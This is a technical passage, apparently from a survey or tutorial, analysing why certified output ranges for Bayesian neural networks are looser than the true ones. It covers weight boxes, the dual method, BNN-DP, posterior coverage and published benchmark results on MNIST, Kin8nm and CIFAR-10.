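| 3 | 0.0012 | about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.79 |

To extend a certificate to the full Gaussian posterior, we can assume the worst case for the probability mass outside the truncated region, as the weight-box method does. If the truncated region has probability p, the expected difference between the rival's probability and that of the predicted class is at most pD + (1 − p). With p = 0.0012, this bound is close to 1 for any D, so it cannot certify the prediction. If we truncated at 5 standard deviations, the larger network would be certified for D below about −0.27, but the wider activation intervals would make such a D harder to reach.

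Truncation may change the predictions only slightly, despite the tiny mass. In a typical draw from the larger posterior, about 1,100 of the 407,050 weights lie more than 3 standard deviations from their means, most of them only slightly. Truncation reduces each weight's variance by 2.7%, and in the two-weight network it changes the expected output from 1.083x to 1.080x. The expected outputs with and without truncation may be just as close in a large network, but the certificate does not prove it. A user who wants the guarantee to apply can deploy the truncated BNN by redrawing any weight that falls outside its interval. Dropout doesn't need this change because its weights are already bounded.

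## Why is the certified range wider than the true one?

The certified range depends on the method as well as the network. For the two-weight network, BNN-DP gives the true range, while a single weight box gives a range more than 20 times as wide. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* describes relaxation losses as the drawback of methods that scale to larger networks. These losses have several causes, and each responds differently to refinement, which means splitting inputs, weights or activations into smaller regions and bounding each region separately.

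### Minimising before averaging

The true minimum A occurs at one input, shared by all the networks in the posterior. The weight-box formula lets each box use its own worst input, which can only lower the result. For any input x′ in T, the minimum of g(x, w) over T is at most g(x′, w). Averaging over w gives

E[ min over x of g(x, w) ] ≤ m(x′).

Since this holds at every x′, the average of the minima is at most the minimum of the average.

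For example, a Bayesian neural network might output w·x on the input set T = [−1, 1], where w is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The expected output is 0 at every input, but each of the two possible networks reaches −1 at one end of T and 1 at the other. The certified range is therefore [−1, 1], and all of its width is relaxation loss.

Smaller weight boxes cannot remove this loss, because it remains even when each box contains a single network. Wicker and colleagues note that their bounds may not converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, which they attribute to errors in bound propagation. Propagation makes no error in this example, so the order of minimising and averaging is a separate cause of looseness.

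Splitting the input set T into smaller pieces narrows the certified range. Suppose T is split into N equal pieces of width 2/N. On the piece [a, a + 2/N], one network has minimum a and the other has minimum −a − 2/N, which average −1/N. The maxima average 1/N. Every piece gives the same interval, so the certified range for all of T shrinks to [−1/N, 1/N]. For an image of 784 pixels, however, splitting each pixel's interval in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

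In stochastic programming, the study of optimisation under uncertainty, the standard term for this gap is the expected value of perfect information (*Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making*, 2024). It is what a decision maker gains in the "wait-and-see" version of a problem, by choosing after seeing the random outcome. Here the decision maker is an attacker, and the gap is what the attacker would gain by seeing the sampled weights before choosing the input.

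*Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) deliberately uses the same exchange to get lower bounds on costs that are hard to compute, and adds penalties to offset the advantage of advance information. The same method works for the two networks above. We can add a term to each network's output, as long as these terms average to zero over the networks at every input. Adding −w·x makes both outputs 0, which eliminates the loss.

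The loss is largest when the harmful changes to the input differ from network to network. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and each pixel can move by 0.025. The expected output is then 0 for every input. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower the output by 0.025 Σ|wⱼ|, which averages 1.56, so the loss is 1.56. If the weights had mean 0.2 instead, each weight would have the same sign in nearly all the networks, and the loss would fall to 0.03. BNN-DP avoids this loss on linear functions because it averages before it searches over T.

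### Adding up extreme weights

A weight box also allows all of its weights to be extreme at once. Take n inputs of size 1, each multiplied by an independent weight with standard deviation σ. The variances add, so the sum has standard deviation σ√n. If each weight's interval extends c standard deviations either side of its mean, the half-widths add directly, and the interval for the sum has half-width cσn. For c = 3:

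| Inputs | Standard deviation of the sum | Three of these | Half-width from weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 3σ | 3σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 30σ | 300σ |
| 10,000 | 100σ | 300σ | 30,000σ |

With 100 inputs, the upper end of the interval is 30 standard deviations from the mean of the sum. The sum reaches it only if all 100 weights are at their upper limits, and the probability that they all come out at least that high is about 10⁻²⁸⁷.

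Even the third column is wider than necessary for the expected output. The mean of a sum depends only on the weights' means, so their spread matters only when a non-linear function follows. If the 100 weights have mean 0 and their sum enters a ReLU, the mean activation is 0.399 × 10σ, or about 4σ, while the interval for the activation is [0, 300σ].

Berrada and colleagues call this worst-case treatment of random variables too pessimistic. In their worked example, it gives an upper bound of 1 on an average of about 0.61.

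Refinement tightens the bound here, but slowly. Cutting every weight's interval at its mean raises the lower bound on the expected sum from −300σ to −150σ, but produces 2¹⁰⁰ boxes, about 10³⁰. Because the sum is a single Gaussian variable, BNN-DP can divide the range of one pre-activation instead of the ranges of 100 weights.

### Forgetting that units share an input

Interval propagation ignores the relations between units that share an input. For h₁ − h₂ = (w₁ − w₂)x, it gave [−1.3, 1.3], but the true range is [−0.4, 0.4].

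*InTAct* (2025) distinguishes this dependency problem from the wrapping effect, which arises when interval propagation encloses each layer's output in a new box. Suppose two inputs each range over [−1, 1], forming a square, and each layer rotates its input by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square around the rotated one has sides √2 times as long, and interval propagation passes this larger square to the next layer. After eight layers the rotations add up to a full turn, so the true output is the original square, but the computed intervals are (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide.

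The effect grows with the number of dimensions. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that a random rotation or reflection in n dimensions widens the intervals by a factor of about √(2n/π). Over several such layers, the true range grows by this factor only once, while interval propagation applies it at every layer. With 100 units per layer the factor is about 8, so after four layers the intervals are roughly 500 times as wide as they should be.

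Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the same loss as the ratio of the true width to the interval width. In a linear network with two weight matrices, the true half-width for inputs within ε is |W₂W₁|ε, where the bars take the absolute value of each entry. Interval propagation computes |W₂||W₁|ε instead, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. For random Gaussian weights, the ratio falls as one over the square root of the number of hidden units, and with 500 units it is 0.056. With six layers of that width, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, helps little. One such network for CIFAR-10 had a ratio of 0.001. All these figures are for fixed weights, so a weight box would add further loss.

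Halving the range of x would halve the excess width for h₁ − h₂, and linear bound propagation removed the excess entirely. But linear methods often use interval arithmetic to find the range of each pre-activation, which indirectly makes the bounds loose again. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that loose ranges in early layers produce weaker relaxations in later ones.

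### Straight lines around curved functions

Affine bounds follow linear dependence exactly, but they miss curvature. This was the source of the 0.184 loss for a single unit with x in [−1, 1]. A standard result gives the general size. If a function's second derivative is at most M in absolute value on an interval of width h, the chord is never more than Mh²/8 away from the function. For the mean activation g(μ, σ) with σ fixed, M is 0.399/σ, so the chord's error is at most about

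0.05 h²/σ.

Halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter. *BernBRS* (2026) proves a bound with the same quadratic rate for networks with polynomial activation functions.

Bounding the product of an uncertain weight w and activation z also widens the range. McCormick's lower bound is below wz by exactly (w − w⁻)(z − z⁻), where w⁻ and z⁻ are the lower ends of the two intervals. This gap is at most the product of the interval widths, so halving both widths quarters the largest error.

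A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and its chord over an input range [−a, a] passes a/2 above that corner. Halving the range only halves this error, but cutting the range at the corner removes it completely, because the ReLU is linear on each side. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) calls a unit stable when its input interval lies on one side of the corner. In a BNN, averaging over Gaussian weights rounds off the corner, so no interval is perfectly stable, but the curvature soon becomes negligible. The second derivative is only 0.00013/σ at four standard deviations from the corner.

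Another limit remains if the bounds treat each unit separately. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls it the convex relaxation barrier, and describes methods that get past it by bounding several units together. In the earlier example, two units have identical pre-activations and output weights 1 and −1, so their expected outputs cancel. For x in [−1, 1], any line above the mean activation must be at least 0.583 at x = 0, and any line below it must be at most 0.399. The loss is therefore at least 0.184 at each end of the range, whichever lines are chosen. A bound on the pair could use the equality of the two mean activations to give exactly 0. Cutting T into smaller pieces also reduces the loss, but it does so by reducing the curvature within each piece.

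### Probability outside the boxes

In classification, any probability mass that the boxes leave uncovered adds its full amount to the width of the certified range. Larger boxes leave less uncovered, but they contain more extreme weights. For the MNIST network, which has 407,050 weights and biases, a single box has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations either side of each mean to leave only 1% uncovered. This makes every weight interval nearly twice as wide as it would be with a margin of 3 standard deviations.

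BNN-DP loses tightness in a similar way in the unbounded remainder outside each main box. The tail bound printed by Adams and colleagues does not depend on where the tail begins, so a larger box does not reduce it. Suppose a layer has 64 units with standard Gaussian pre-activations, and the affine upper bound in the remainder has slope 0.1 in each activation. The printed bound then contributes 2.55 for any box size. The exact contribution is about 0.011 for a box of 4 standard deviations and almost nothing for one of 6.

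### How losses add up across layers

For the layer-by-layer method, we can write the total loss as an exact sum. At each layer, the method replaces a function with a simpler one below it. Call the difference the slack. With two hidden layers,

s₂(z) = V₂(z) − V₂⁻(z),

s₁(z) = E[ V₂⁻(ReLU(W₁z + b₁)) ] − V₁⁻(z),

s₀(x) = E[ V₁⁻(ReLU(W₀x + b₀)) ] − V₀⁻(x).

None of these can be negative. The true value function V₁(z) is the average of V₂(z₂), where z₂ = ReLU(W₁z + b₁). Subtracting V₁⁻(z), and adding and subtracting the average of V₂⁻(z₂), gives

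V₁(z) − V₁⁻(z) = E[ V₂(z₂) − V₂⁻(z₂) ] + s₁(z) = E[ s₂(z₂) ] + s₁(z).

Repeating the step for the first layer gives

m(x) − V₀⁻(x) = s₀(x) + E[ s₁(z₁) ] + E[ s₂(z₂) ],

where z₁ and z₂ are now the random activations that the BNN produces from x. A deeper network adds one term per layer, and the upper bound obeys the same identity with the signs reversed.

The loss at an input is therefore the slack averaged along the path that the activations take. A relaxation can be very loose in a region without adding much to the loss if the activations rarely fall there. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, make a related point about networks with fixed weights. They compare a ReLU whose input ranges over [−2, 18] with one whose input ranges over [−4, 4]. At the input where their proof fails, the pre-activations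 are 8 and 0. The chord is too high by 1.0 for the wide-range unit and by 2.0 for the narrow-range unit, so splitting the narrow-range unit removes more of the error.

The identity also implies that A − L, the error in the final bound, is at least the loss at the input where m is lowest and at most the loss at the input where V₀⁻ is lowest.

The dual method computes a sum similar to the identity above, but uses the maximum of each layer's leftover term instead of its average. In the two-weight network at x = 2, with multiplier (2/3)u, the hidden layer's leftover term is ReLU(u) − (2/3)u. Its average is 0.83, and its maximum is 2.67, reached at u = −4 and u = 8. The difference, 1.84, is the whole gap between the certified upper bound of 4 and the truncated network's true maximum of 2.16. Both maximizing values of u lie 3 standard deviations from the mean, so the least likely pre-activations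 determine the bound.

Each additional layer adds terms to the sum. The slack in each layer also tends to increase with depth, because the relaxations must cover the wide region over which random activations spread.

The network's width affects the slack because the units' errors add up without cancelling. If V₁⁻ has coefficient aᵢ for unit i, an error of eᵢ in that unit's mean activation adds |aᵢ|eᵢ to the slack, whatever the sign of aᵢ. The units' real contributions, however, have both signs and partly offset each other. If the coefficients have size 1/√n for n units, a common scale for random weights, and each unit has an error of 0.184, the slack is 1.84 with 100 units and 3.68 with 400.

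Posterior variance tightens the bound by smoothing the mean activation, which reduces curvature, but loosens it by spreading the activations that enter the next layer. In the earlier two-layer example, the first pre-activation had mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the upper bound from a single main box was 0.50 above the true value. If we raise the standard deviation to 2 and again use a box of 3 standard deviations, the upper bound becomes 1.37 and the true value 0.23, so the gap grows from 0.50 to 1.14.

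A smaller T reduces s₀, roughly in proportion to the square of T's width when curvature is the cause. It does not remove the slack from later layers, because even if T is a single point, z₁ is still random and E[s₁(z₁)] is generally positive. The two-layer example had only one input, so its true range had no width, yet the method still overestimated the expected output. Removing this slack requires smaller cells in the space of activations. With one hidden layer and a regression output, by contrast, s₀ is the only term, and it vanishes as T shrinks to a point.

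### When a proof fails

A certified range can include unsafe values that the network cannot produce. Mao and colleagues give an example with two classes in which class 1 wins as long as the class 2 score minus the class 1 score is below zero. The true maximum of this difference over the input set is −0.3, so the network is robust. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.6, which is above zero, so it cannot certify that the network is robust.

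When a proof fails, we can check the input where the lower function V₀⁻ is smallest. For a network with fixed weights, running the network on this input shows whether it really fails there. Li and colleagues call the input a spurious counterexample if the relaxed network fails there but the real one does not. For a BNN, we can instead compute a certified range with T reduced to this one point. If the upper bound is below the required value, the BNN provably fails at this input. If the lower bound is above the required value, this input is safe, although another may not be. If the required value lies between the two bounds, we still don't know whether the BNN fails at this input.

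Looseness also makes models harder to compare. In their collision-avoidance study, Wicker and colleagues certified higher lower bounds for BNNs trained with HMC than for variational ones, and took this as a sign that the HMC networks were more robust. But each HMC box contained a single network, while the variational boxes extended 2.5 standard deviations either side of the sampled weights. Part of the difference may therefore come from the relaxation rather than the networks.

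## Why do these methods reach larger networks, and what stops them?

Relaxation widens the certified range, but it needs only a few simple operations per weight, so certification is feasible for networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. The computation finishes even on very large networks, though the resulting range may be too wide to be useful.

### What an exact answer would take

Mixed-integer linear solvers cannot handle products of unknown weights. A solver that could would find the most extreme weights, but the expected output is an average over all of them. An exact method would have to integrate over the weights for each pattern of active and inactive units, and 100 hidden units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. It would also have to find the extremes of the result over T.

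Regression with a finite list of networks is an exception in principle. Each network is piecewise linear in x, so their average is too, and a single mixed-integer problem can encode all the networks with a shared input. This problem needs one binary variable per hidden unit per network, or 51,200 for 100 networks of 512 hidden units each.

### The cost of one pass

Interval propagation computes four corner products for each weight, or about 2.7 million multiplications per weight box in an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units. Wicker and colleagues give the amount of computation as proportional to K·n·m, where K is the number of hidden layers and n × m is the size of the largest weight matrix.

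For linear propagation they give K²·n·m, because each layer's bounds also involve all the earlier layers. This count is right for bounding one unit per layer, but the method has to bound every unit. In the same network, the second layer has 512 units, and each unit combines 512 bounds that have 784 input coefficients apiece. This takes about 206 million multiplications for the layer, which a modern processor can still do quickly.

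The probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. Computing it and propagation run one after the other, so their running times add, although Wicker and colleagues multiply them. The total is then roughly the time for one pass times the number of boxes. Correcting for overlaps adds a calculation for each pair of boxes, which means 10 calculations for 5 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000.

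Layer-by-layer averaging also needs only a few operations per weight to find the mean and variance of each pre-activation. It repeats these operations for every pair of regions in neighbouring layers, which makes four pairs if each layer has a main box and a remainder. Adams and colleagues state that the total computation is polynomial in depth and width.

With refinement, the number of cells grows exponentially, because halving the intervals of n neurons gives 2ⁿ cells. Halving ten in each of two neighbouring layers gives about a million pairs of cells. Adams and colleagues argue that only a few neurons are usually active, so only those need splitting. They cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a small part of a network can often be trained to match the whole. That hypothesis is about training, and we can't infer from it how many neurons must be split to get a tight bound on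 a BNN's average output.

### Coverage against width

For weight boxes, the cost of a pass matters less than the number and size of the boxes. By the product formula for independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends c standard deviations either side of each of n means has probability

(2Φ(c) − 1)ⁿ.

For 2,500 weights to reach 0.99, each weight must stay in its interval with probability 0.999996, which requires c ≈ 4.6.

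A small example shows how such a box affects the output. The network has one input, two hidden layers of 49 units each, one output and no biases, for a total of 2,499 weights. Every weight has mean 0, with standard deviation 1 in the first layer and 1/7 in the others. When the input is 1, the expected output is exactly 0, and the outputs of networks sampled from this distribution have a standard deviation of 0.5.

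| Margin (standard deviations) | Probability of the box | Outputs in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻⁴¹⁴ | −49 to 49 |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ | −392 to 392 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | −1,323 to 1,323 |
| 4 | 0.85 | −3,136 to 3,136 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | −4,769 to 4,769 |

Better propagation cannot narrow these ranges, because some networks in the box produce the outputs at each end. With every weight at its upper limit, the output is 49c³. The box that holds 99% of the posterior therefore includes outputs more than 9,000 standard deviations from the average.

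The required margin grows slowly with the number of weights, from 4.6 for 2,500 weights to 5.6 for 407,050. The output range grows much faster. In this example, each additional hidden layer of 49 units multiplies it by 7c, or about 32.

Layer-by-layer averaging returns 0 here because the output weights have mean 0. With other output weights, it would need main boxes for the pre-activations, but these are much smaller than the ranges from a weight box. For 49 units, a box extending 3.7 standard deviations either side of each unit's mean holds 99% of the probability. The main box in the second hidden layer then runs from about −14 to 14, while the weight box allows pre-activations from −148 to 148. Each further layer multiplies the size of the main box by about 3.7, compared with 32 for the ranges from the weight box. This growth is still exponential in depth, and affine bounds over a wide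 box are loose, so deep networks eventually need the computationally intensive refinement.

### Can many narrow boxes replace a wide one?

Batten and colleagues argue that covering the posterior with boxes of a fixed size takes exponentially many boxes. This is easy to prove for independent Gaussian weights. No box of that size has a higher probability than the one centred on the mean, so N boxes cover at most N times that probability.

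In the example, covering half of the posterior with boxes of 3 standard deviations takes at least 430 boxes. Doubling the width of the hidden layers to 98 units gives the network 9,800 weights, and it then needs at least 1.6 × 10¹¹ boxes. Wicker and colleagues say that, for a given approximation error, the number of samples must grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons, but quadratic growth would only raise the 430 boxes to 1,720. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows quadratically with their width, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of weights.

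The alternative is to use a few large boxes. Batten and colleagues note that this becomes more important as networks grow, and that it makes the result depend heavily on how tightly the verifier can bound a large box. When their algorithm for P_safe expanded boxes on MNIST, the bound became meaningful only after eight steps and reached its maximum by the thirteenth. The formula for a box's probability predicts such a sudden rise. In the example above, the probability rises from 0.0012 to 0.85 as the margin increases from 3 to 4.

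### The collision-avoidance certificates

The coverage formula also provides a check on published results. In their collision-avoidance study, Wicker and colleagues used five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. The network has one hidden layer of 125 units. They list four input widths and five possible advisories, which implies 1,255 weights and biases. (Their introduction mentions about 5,000 parameters, which would make the coverage even lower.)

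A box of this size centred on the mean has probability 0.98758¹²⁵⁵, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so five boxes cover less than 10⁻⁶ of the posterior. Boxes centred on random samples cover far less. The difference between two independent draws of a weight has a standard deviation √2 times that of the weight, so the average probability of a sampled box is (2Φ(c/√2) − 1)ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ here.

The lower bound on P_safe is the total probability of the safe boxes, so it cannot exceed 10⁻⁶ either. Yet Wicker and colleagues report P_safe above 0.98 for 74% of the 1.8 million input sets. For the expected output of the variational BNNs, they report an average gap of 0.08 between the upper and lower bounds. The gap is at least as large as the posterior probability outside the boxes, so the boxes must cover at least 0.92 of the posterior on average.

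These results are inconsistent with the paper's stated settings and its formula for the probability of a box. To reach a probability of 0.98, a single box would need a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations if centred on the mean, and about 6.1 if centred on a typical sample. The pseudocode multiplies the margin by the posterior variance instead of the standard deviation, but this makes the boxes even smaller when the standard deviation is below 1. Scaling the margin by something larger, such as the prior's standard deviation, might give enough coverage, but the paper describes scaling by the posterior.

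Batten and colleagues found and corrected an error in the official code for the earlier method of Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues before making their comparisons. The error affected the code's P_safe calculation, and it may or may not explain the collision-avoidance figures.

The image experiments have the same problem. For traffic signs, Wicker and colleagues used three boxes with a margin of 3 standard deviations on a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters. If all the parameters have independent Gaussian posteriors, each box has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵⁵³. The lower bound of 0.81 for the 50 km/h sign, described at the beginning, would require the boxes together to have a probability of at least 0.81. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the certificates for these Gaussian BNNs are not reliable evidence of what weight boxes can do. HMC posteriors avoid this problem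 because each sampled network has a fixed share of the probability.

In the 2024 conference version, Wicker and colleagues vary the margin and report that one sampled box can give a lower bound of 0.8 on P_safe for the collision-avoidance task. The formula allows this if the margin is about 5.3 standard deviations.

### The largest certified networks

The table lists the largest networks, and one deeper network, from papers on these methods published between 2021 and 2023. Later work may have reached larger or deeper networks. The radii are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

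| Source | Network | Weights and biases | Result for the expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 1,863,690 | 42.4% of images at radius 0.001, truncated weights |
| Wicker and colleagues | Traffic signs, convolutional | 471,000 | 53.8% of images at radius 2/255, coverage unexplained |
| Adams and colleagues | MNIST, 1 × 512 | 407,050 | Average radius 0.0131, full posterior |
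| Adams and colleagues | MNIST, 3 × 64 | 59,210 | Average radius 0.0032, full posterior |

The 2024 version by Wicker and colleagues also reports non-trivial certificates for BNNs with four hidden layers and more than 16,000 inputs.

A certificate for a large network can be valid but nearly uninformative. Ordinary digital images have 256 brightness levels, so the smallest change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The radius for the 2 × 1024 network is a quarter of that, and the average radius for the 3 × 64 network is also below 1/255. A certificate with a radius this small does not cover even a one-level change to a single pixel. The average radius for the 1 × 512 network covers changes of three levels. This makes it the largest network in the table with an informative certificate for the full Gaussian posterior, provided the code uses correct versions of the misprinted formulas.

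In regression, too, a method can finish without giving a useful answer. On a robot-arm task, BNN-DP produced a range about 1,700 times as wide for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units as for a network with one, even though the larger network's input box was 20 times smaller. Batten and colleagues also ran their algorithms on the 2 × 1024 MNIST network, where the lower bound on P_safe was zero. For CIFAR-10, they used five convolutional layers with fixed weights followed by three Bayesian layers, and reported results only for a radius of 0, which allows no change to the image.

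The spread of the posterior matters as much as the number of weights. Batten and colleagues report that the six MNIST networks taken from the earlier work had standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵. In the 1 × 512 network, varying the weights within a box that holds 99% of such a posterior can shift a first-layer pre-activation by at most 0.044, so the networks in the box are almost identical. For the 1 × 256 network, the bound on P_safe was above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89.1% of the correctly classified images, as expected if nearly all the sampled networks behave alike.

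Batten and colleagues therefore trained two more networks with standard deviations of about 10⁻³, but these had only 50 and 150 units per layer. The six networks that Berrada and colleagues certified have the same sizes and origin as the earlier networks, whose weight distributions were narrower. The BNN with 1.86 million weights at the top of the table may therefore be close to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

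## How loose are the bounds in published experiments?

Papers usually report tightness as the width of the certified range, U − L, known as γ-robustness. This width is the sum of the real variation of the expected output over T, B − A, and the relaxation loss. A range 0.3 wide can therefore come from an exact method applied to a network whose expected output varies by 0.3 over T, or from a loose method applied to one whose expected output barely changes.

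### Separating the loss from real variation

To separate the two parts, we need a reference interval that lies inside the true range. One way is to search T for the inputs with the lowest and highest averages A′ and B′, computed over a large sample of networks. The loss is then at most

(U − L) − (B′ − A′),

apart from sampling error. A softmax probability has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average over 1,000 networks has a standard error of at most 0.016. The search tends to pick inputs where this error is large, so the final averages need a fresh sample of networks.

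The loss is easier to measure in two special cases. If T is a single input, B − A is zero, so the whole width is loss. In regression with one hidden layer, the formula for the mean of a rectified Gaussian gives the exact expected output at any input, so the reference can be computed without sampling networks.

Few published tests include a reference value to compare the bounds with. Berrada and colleagues list accuracy under attack next to the certified percentages at the same radius, and the gaps range from 2 to 32 percentage points. Wicker and colleagues attacked an MNIST example 100 times, using 25 gradient steps each time to lower the expected probability of the true class. Every result was above the certified lower bound, as it must be if the bound is sound. They plot the gap but don't give a number for it. Because every attack pushed the probability down, the test provides little evidence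 about the upper bound.

Batten and colleagues provide a sampled reference for probabilistic robustness, P_safe, but not for the expected output. They also report accuracy under attack, but these accuracies cannot serve as a reference because the attacks use a radius of 0.05 and the certificates use radii of 0.025 or less.

### BNN-DP on regression

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP's bounds with the true mean only by eye, on two BNNs trained on noisy samples of a sine curve. One had a single hidden layer of 2,048 units and the other had two layers of 64. In the plots, the affine bounds follow the mean closely over the chosen input interval.

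For comparison, they ran the dual method of Berrada and colleagues on the same networks. With weights limited to within 3 standard deviations of their means, it returned [−7.07, 9.31] for the first network and [−0.65, 1.54] for the second. A sine curve spans 2 units, so the first range is about eight times as wide. Even with a limit of 1 standard deviation, which keeps about 10⁻¹⁰¹⁹ of the posterior probability, the range for the first network was [−1.68, 0.59].

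The main regression tests used Kin8nm, a dataset of readings from a robot arm with eight links, and a sine task with two inputs. The table gives the average width over 100 test points, where ε is how far each input may move in either direction. The dual method's weights are truncated at 5 standard deviations.

| Hidden layers × units | ε | Sine, BNN-DP | Sine, dual | Kin8nm, BNN-DP | Kin8nm, dual |
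|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 1.8 | 0.044 | 0.7 |
| 1 × 256 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 3.0 | 0.040 | 45.4 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 6.4 | 0.041 | 12.6 |
| 2 × 64 | 0.001 | 0.109 | 718 | 0.070 | 31.3 |
| 2 × 128 | 0.001 | 0.239 | 112 | 0.240 | 1,460 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 599 | 0.968 | 9,421 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.0005 | 0.477 | 699 | 0.348 | 12,639 |
| 3 × 128 | 0.0005 | 0.629 | 11,214 | 0.964 | 433,149 |
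| 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 14.18 | 275,408 | 69.49 | 3,441,471 |

For networks with one hidden layer, the width of BNN-DP's bounds stays near 0.04 regardless of the number of units. These are also its most trustworthy results, because a regression network with one hidden layer doesn't need the cells or the tail bounds whose formulas Adams and colleagues misprinted.

The certified range widens with more layers, even though the input box shrinks. The table doesn't give the true range, but the one-layer networks provide a rough estimate of how large it can be. Their true range cannot be wider than the certified one, so their expected output varies by at most about 0.04 at ε = 0.01. Over such small boxes, the true range is roughly proportional to ε. If the deeper networks learned roughly the same function, their expected outputs vary by about 0.004 or less at ε = 0.001, and by about 0.002 or less at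 ε = 0.0005.

By this estimate, relaxation loss makes up more than 90% of the width even for the smallest two-layer networks, and more than 99.9% for three layers of 256 units. The estimate is approximate because a deeper network may have steeper slopes than a shallow one. But for the width of 69.49 to be real variation, the mean prediction would have to change about 34,000 times as fast as the one-layer bounds allow.

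The largest widths also exceed the range of the data, so a user learns nothing useful about the prediction from these bounds. If the two-input task keeps the sine's range of −1 to 1, a width of 14.18 is about seven times the range of the noise-free targets. Adams and colleagues do not give the scale of the Kin8nm targets. If they standardised them, as is common, the bounds are 69 standard deviations apart, whereas nearly all the targets would lie within a few standard deviations of the mean.

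### Is the comparison with the dual method fair?

BNN-DP covers the whole Gaussian posterior, while the dual method covers only the weights inside a cut at 3 or 5 standard deviations. The cut at 3 keeps less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of the posterior probability for the largest regression networks. The cut at 5 keeps at least 92% for every network in the table, which makes that comparison much fairer. Although covering the whole posterior is harder, BNN-DP gives the narrower range in every row, by factors from 16 to about 450,000.

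The dual method's largest widths may partly reflect poor optimisation. For the largest Kin8nm network, its width was 21.9 million with the cut at 3 standard deviations and 3.4 million with the cut at 5. The cut at 3 should give the smaller width, since it allows a smaller range of weights. With linear multipliers, which Berrada and colleagues used for BNNs, the multipliers found for the cut at 5 give a bound at least as tight when applied to the cut at 3, as long as the activation intervals shrink too. If Adams and colleagues also used linear multipliers, their search stopped far from the best ones.

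Running times on these tasks were similar. BNN-DP took an average of 8 seconds per network on the sine task and 13 on Kin8nm, and the dual method took between 7 and 8 seconds on each task.

### Certified radii for image classifiers

For classifiers, Adams and colleagues report the largest radius at which a method certifies the decision, averaged over 100 test images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the dual method again uses a cut at 5 standard deviations.

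| Hidden layers × units | MNIST, BNN-DP | MNIST, dual | Fashion-MNIST, BNN-DP | Fashion-MNIST, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0128 | 0.0077 |
| 1 × 128 | 0.0145 | 0.0091 | 0.0065 | 0.0041 |
| 1 × 256 | 0.0137 | 0.0082 | 0.0081 | 0.0043 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0044 |
| 2 × 64 | 0.0073 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 |
| 2 × 128 | 0.0062 | 0.0028 | 0.0021 | 0.0018 |
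| 2 × 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, BNN-DP certified a radius between 1.2 and 2.5 times as large as the dual method did for every network. It took about 20 seconds on average, compared with around 800 for the dual method.

BNN-DP's advantage in tightness is much smaller here than in regression, likely in part because it bounds the softmax with constants in each cell. The dual method works on the softmax problem directly, which is also why it takes so long.

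These radii rank the two methods but do not show how loose either one is. A certified radius is a lower bound on the smallest radius at which the decision changes. A successful attack at a larger radius would give an upper bound, but Adams and colleagues report no attacks. The one-layer networks that Berrada and colleagues tested kept about 82% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.025, but those were different networks with much narrower posteriors, so that result can't be used to estimate how loose these radii are.

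In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues reran BNN-DP to compare it with a sampling method. BNN-DP's bounds were 0.065 wide on the one-input sine task, 0.137 on Kin8nm and 1.572 on MNIST, where the bounded quantity can only lie between −1 and 1.

### Convolutional networks

The dual method certified larger radii on small convolutional networks whose randomness comes from dropout in the convolutional layers and Gaussian weights in the fully connected layers.

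| Dataset | Convolutional layers | BNN-DP | Dual, cut at 5 | Dual, cut at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.00065 | 0.00112 | 0.00122 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.00061 | 0.00109 | 0.00117 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.00007 | 0.00009 | 0.00010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 0.00021 |

The dual method's radii are 1.3 to 1.9 times as large, though Adams and colleagues call them only slightly larger. They attribute the difference to truncation, since the dual method covers a smaller share of the posterior as the network grows.

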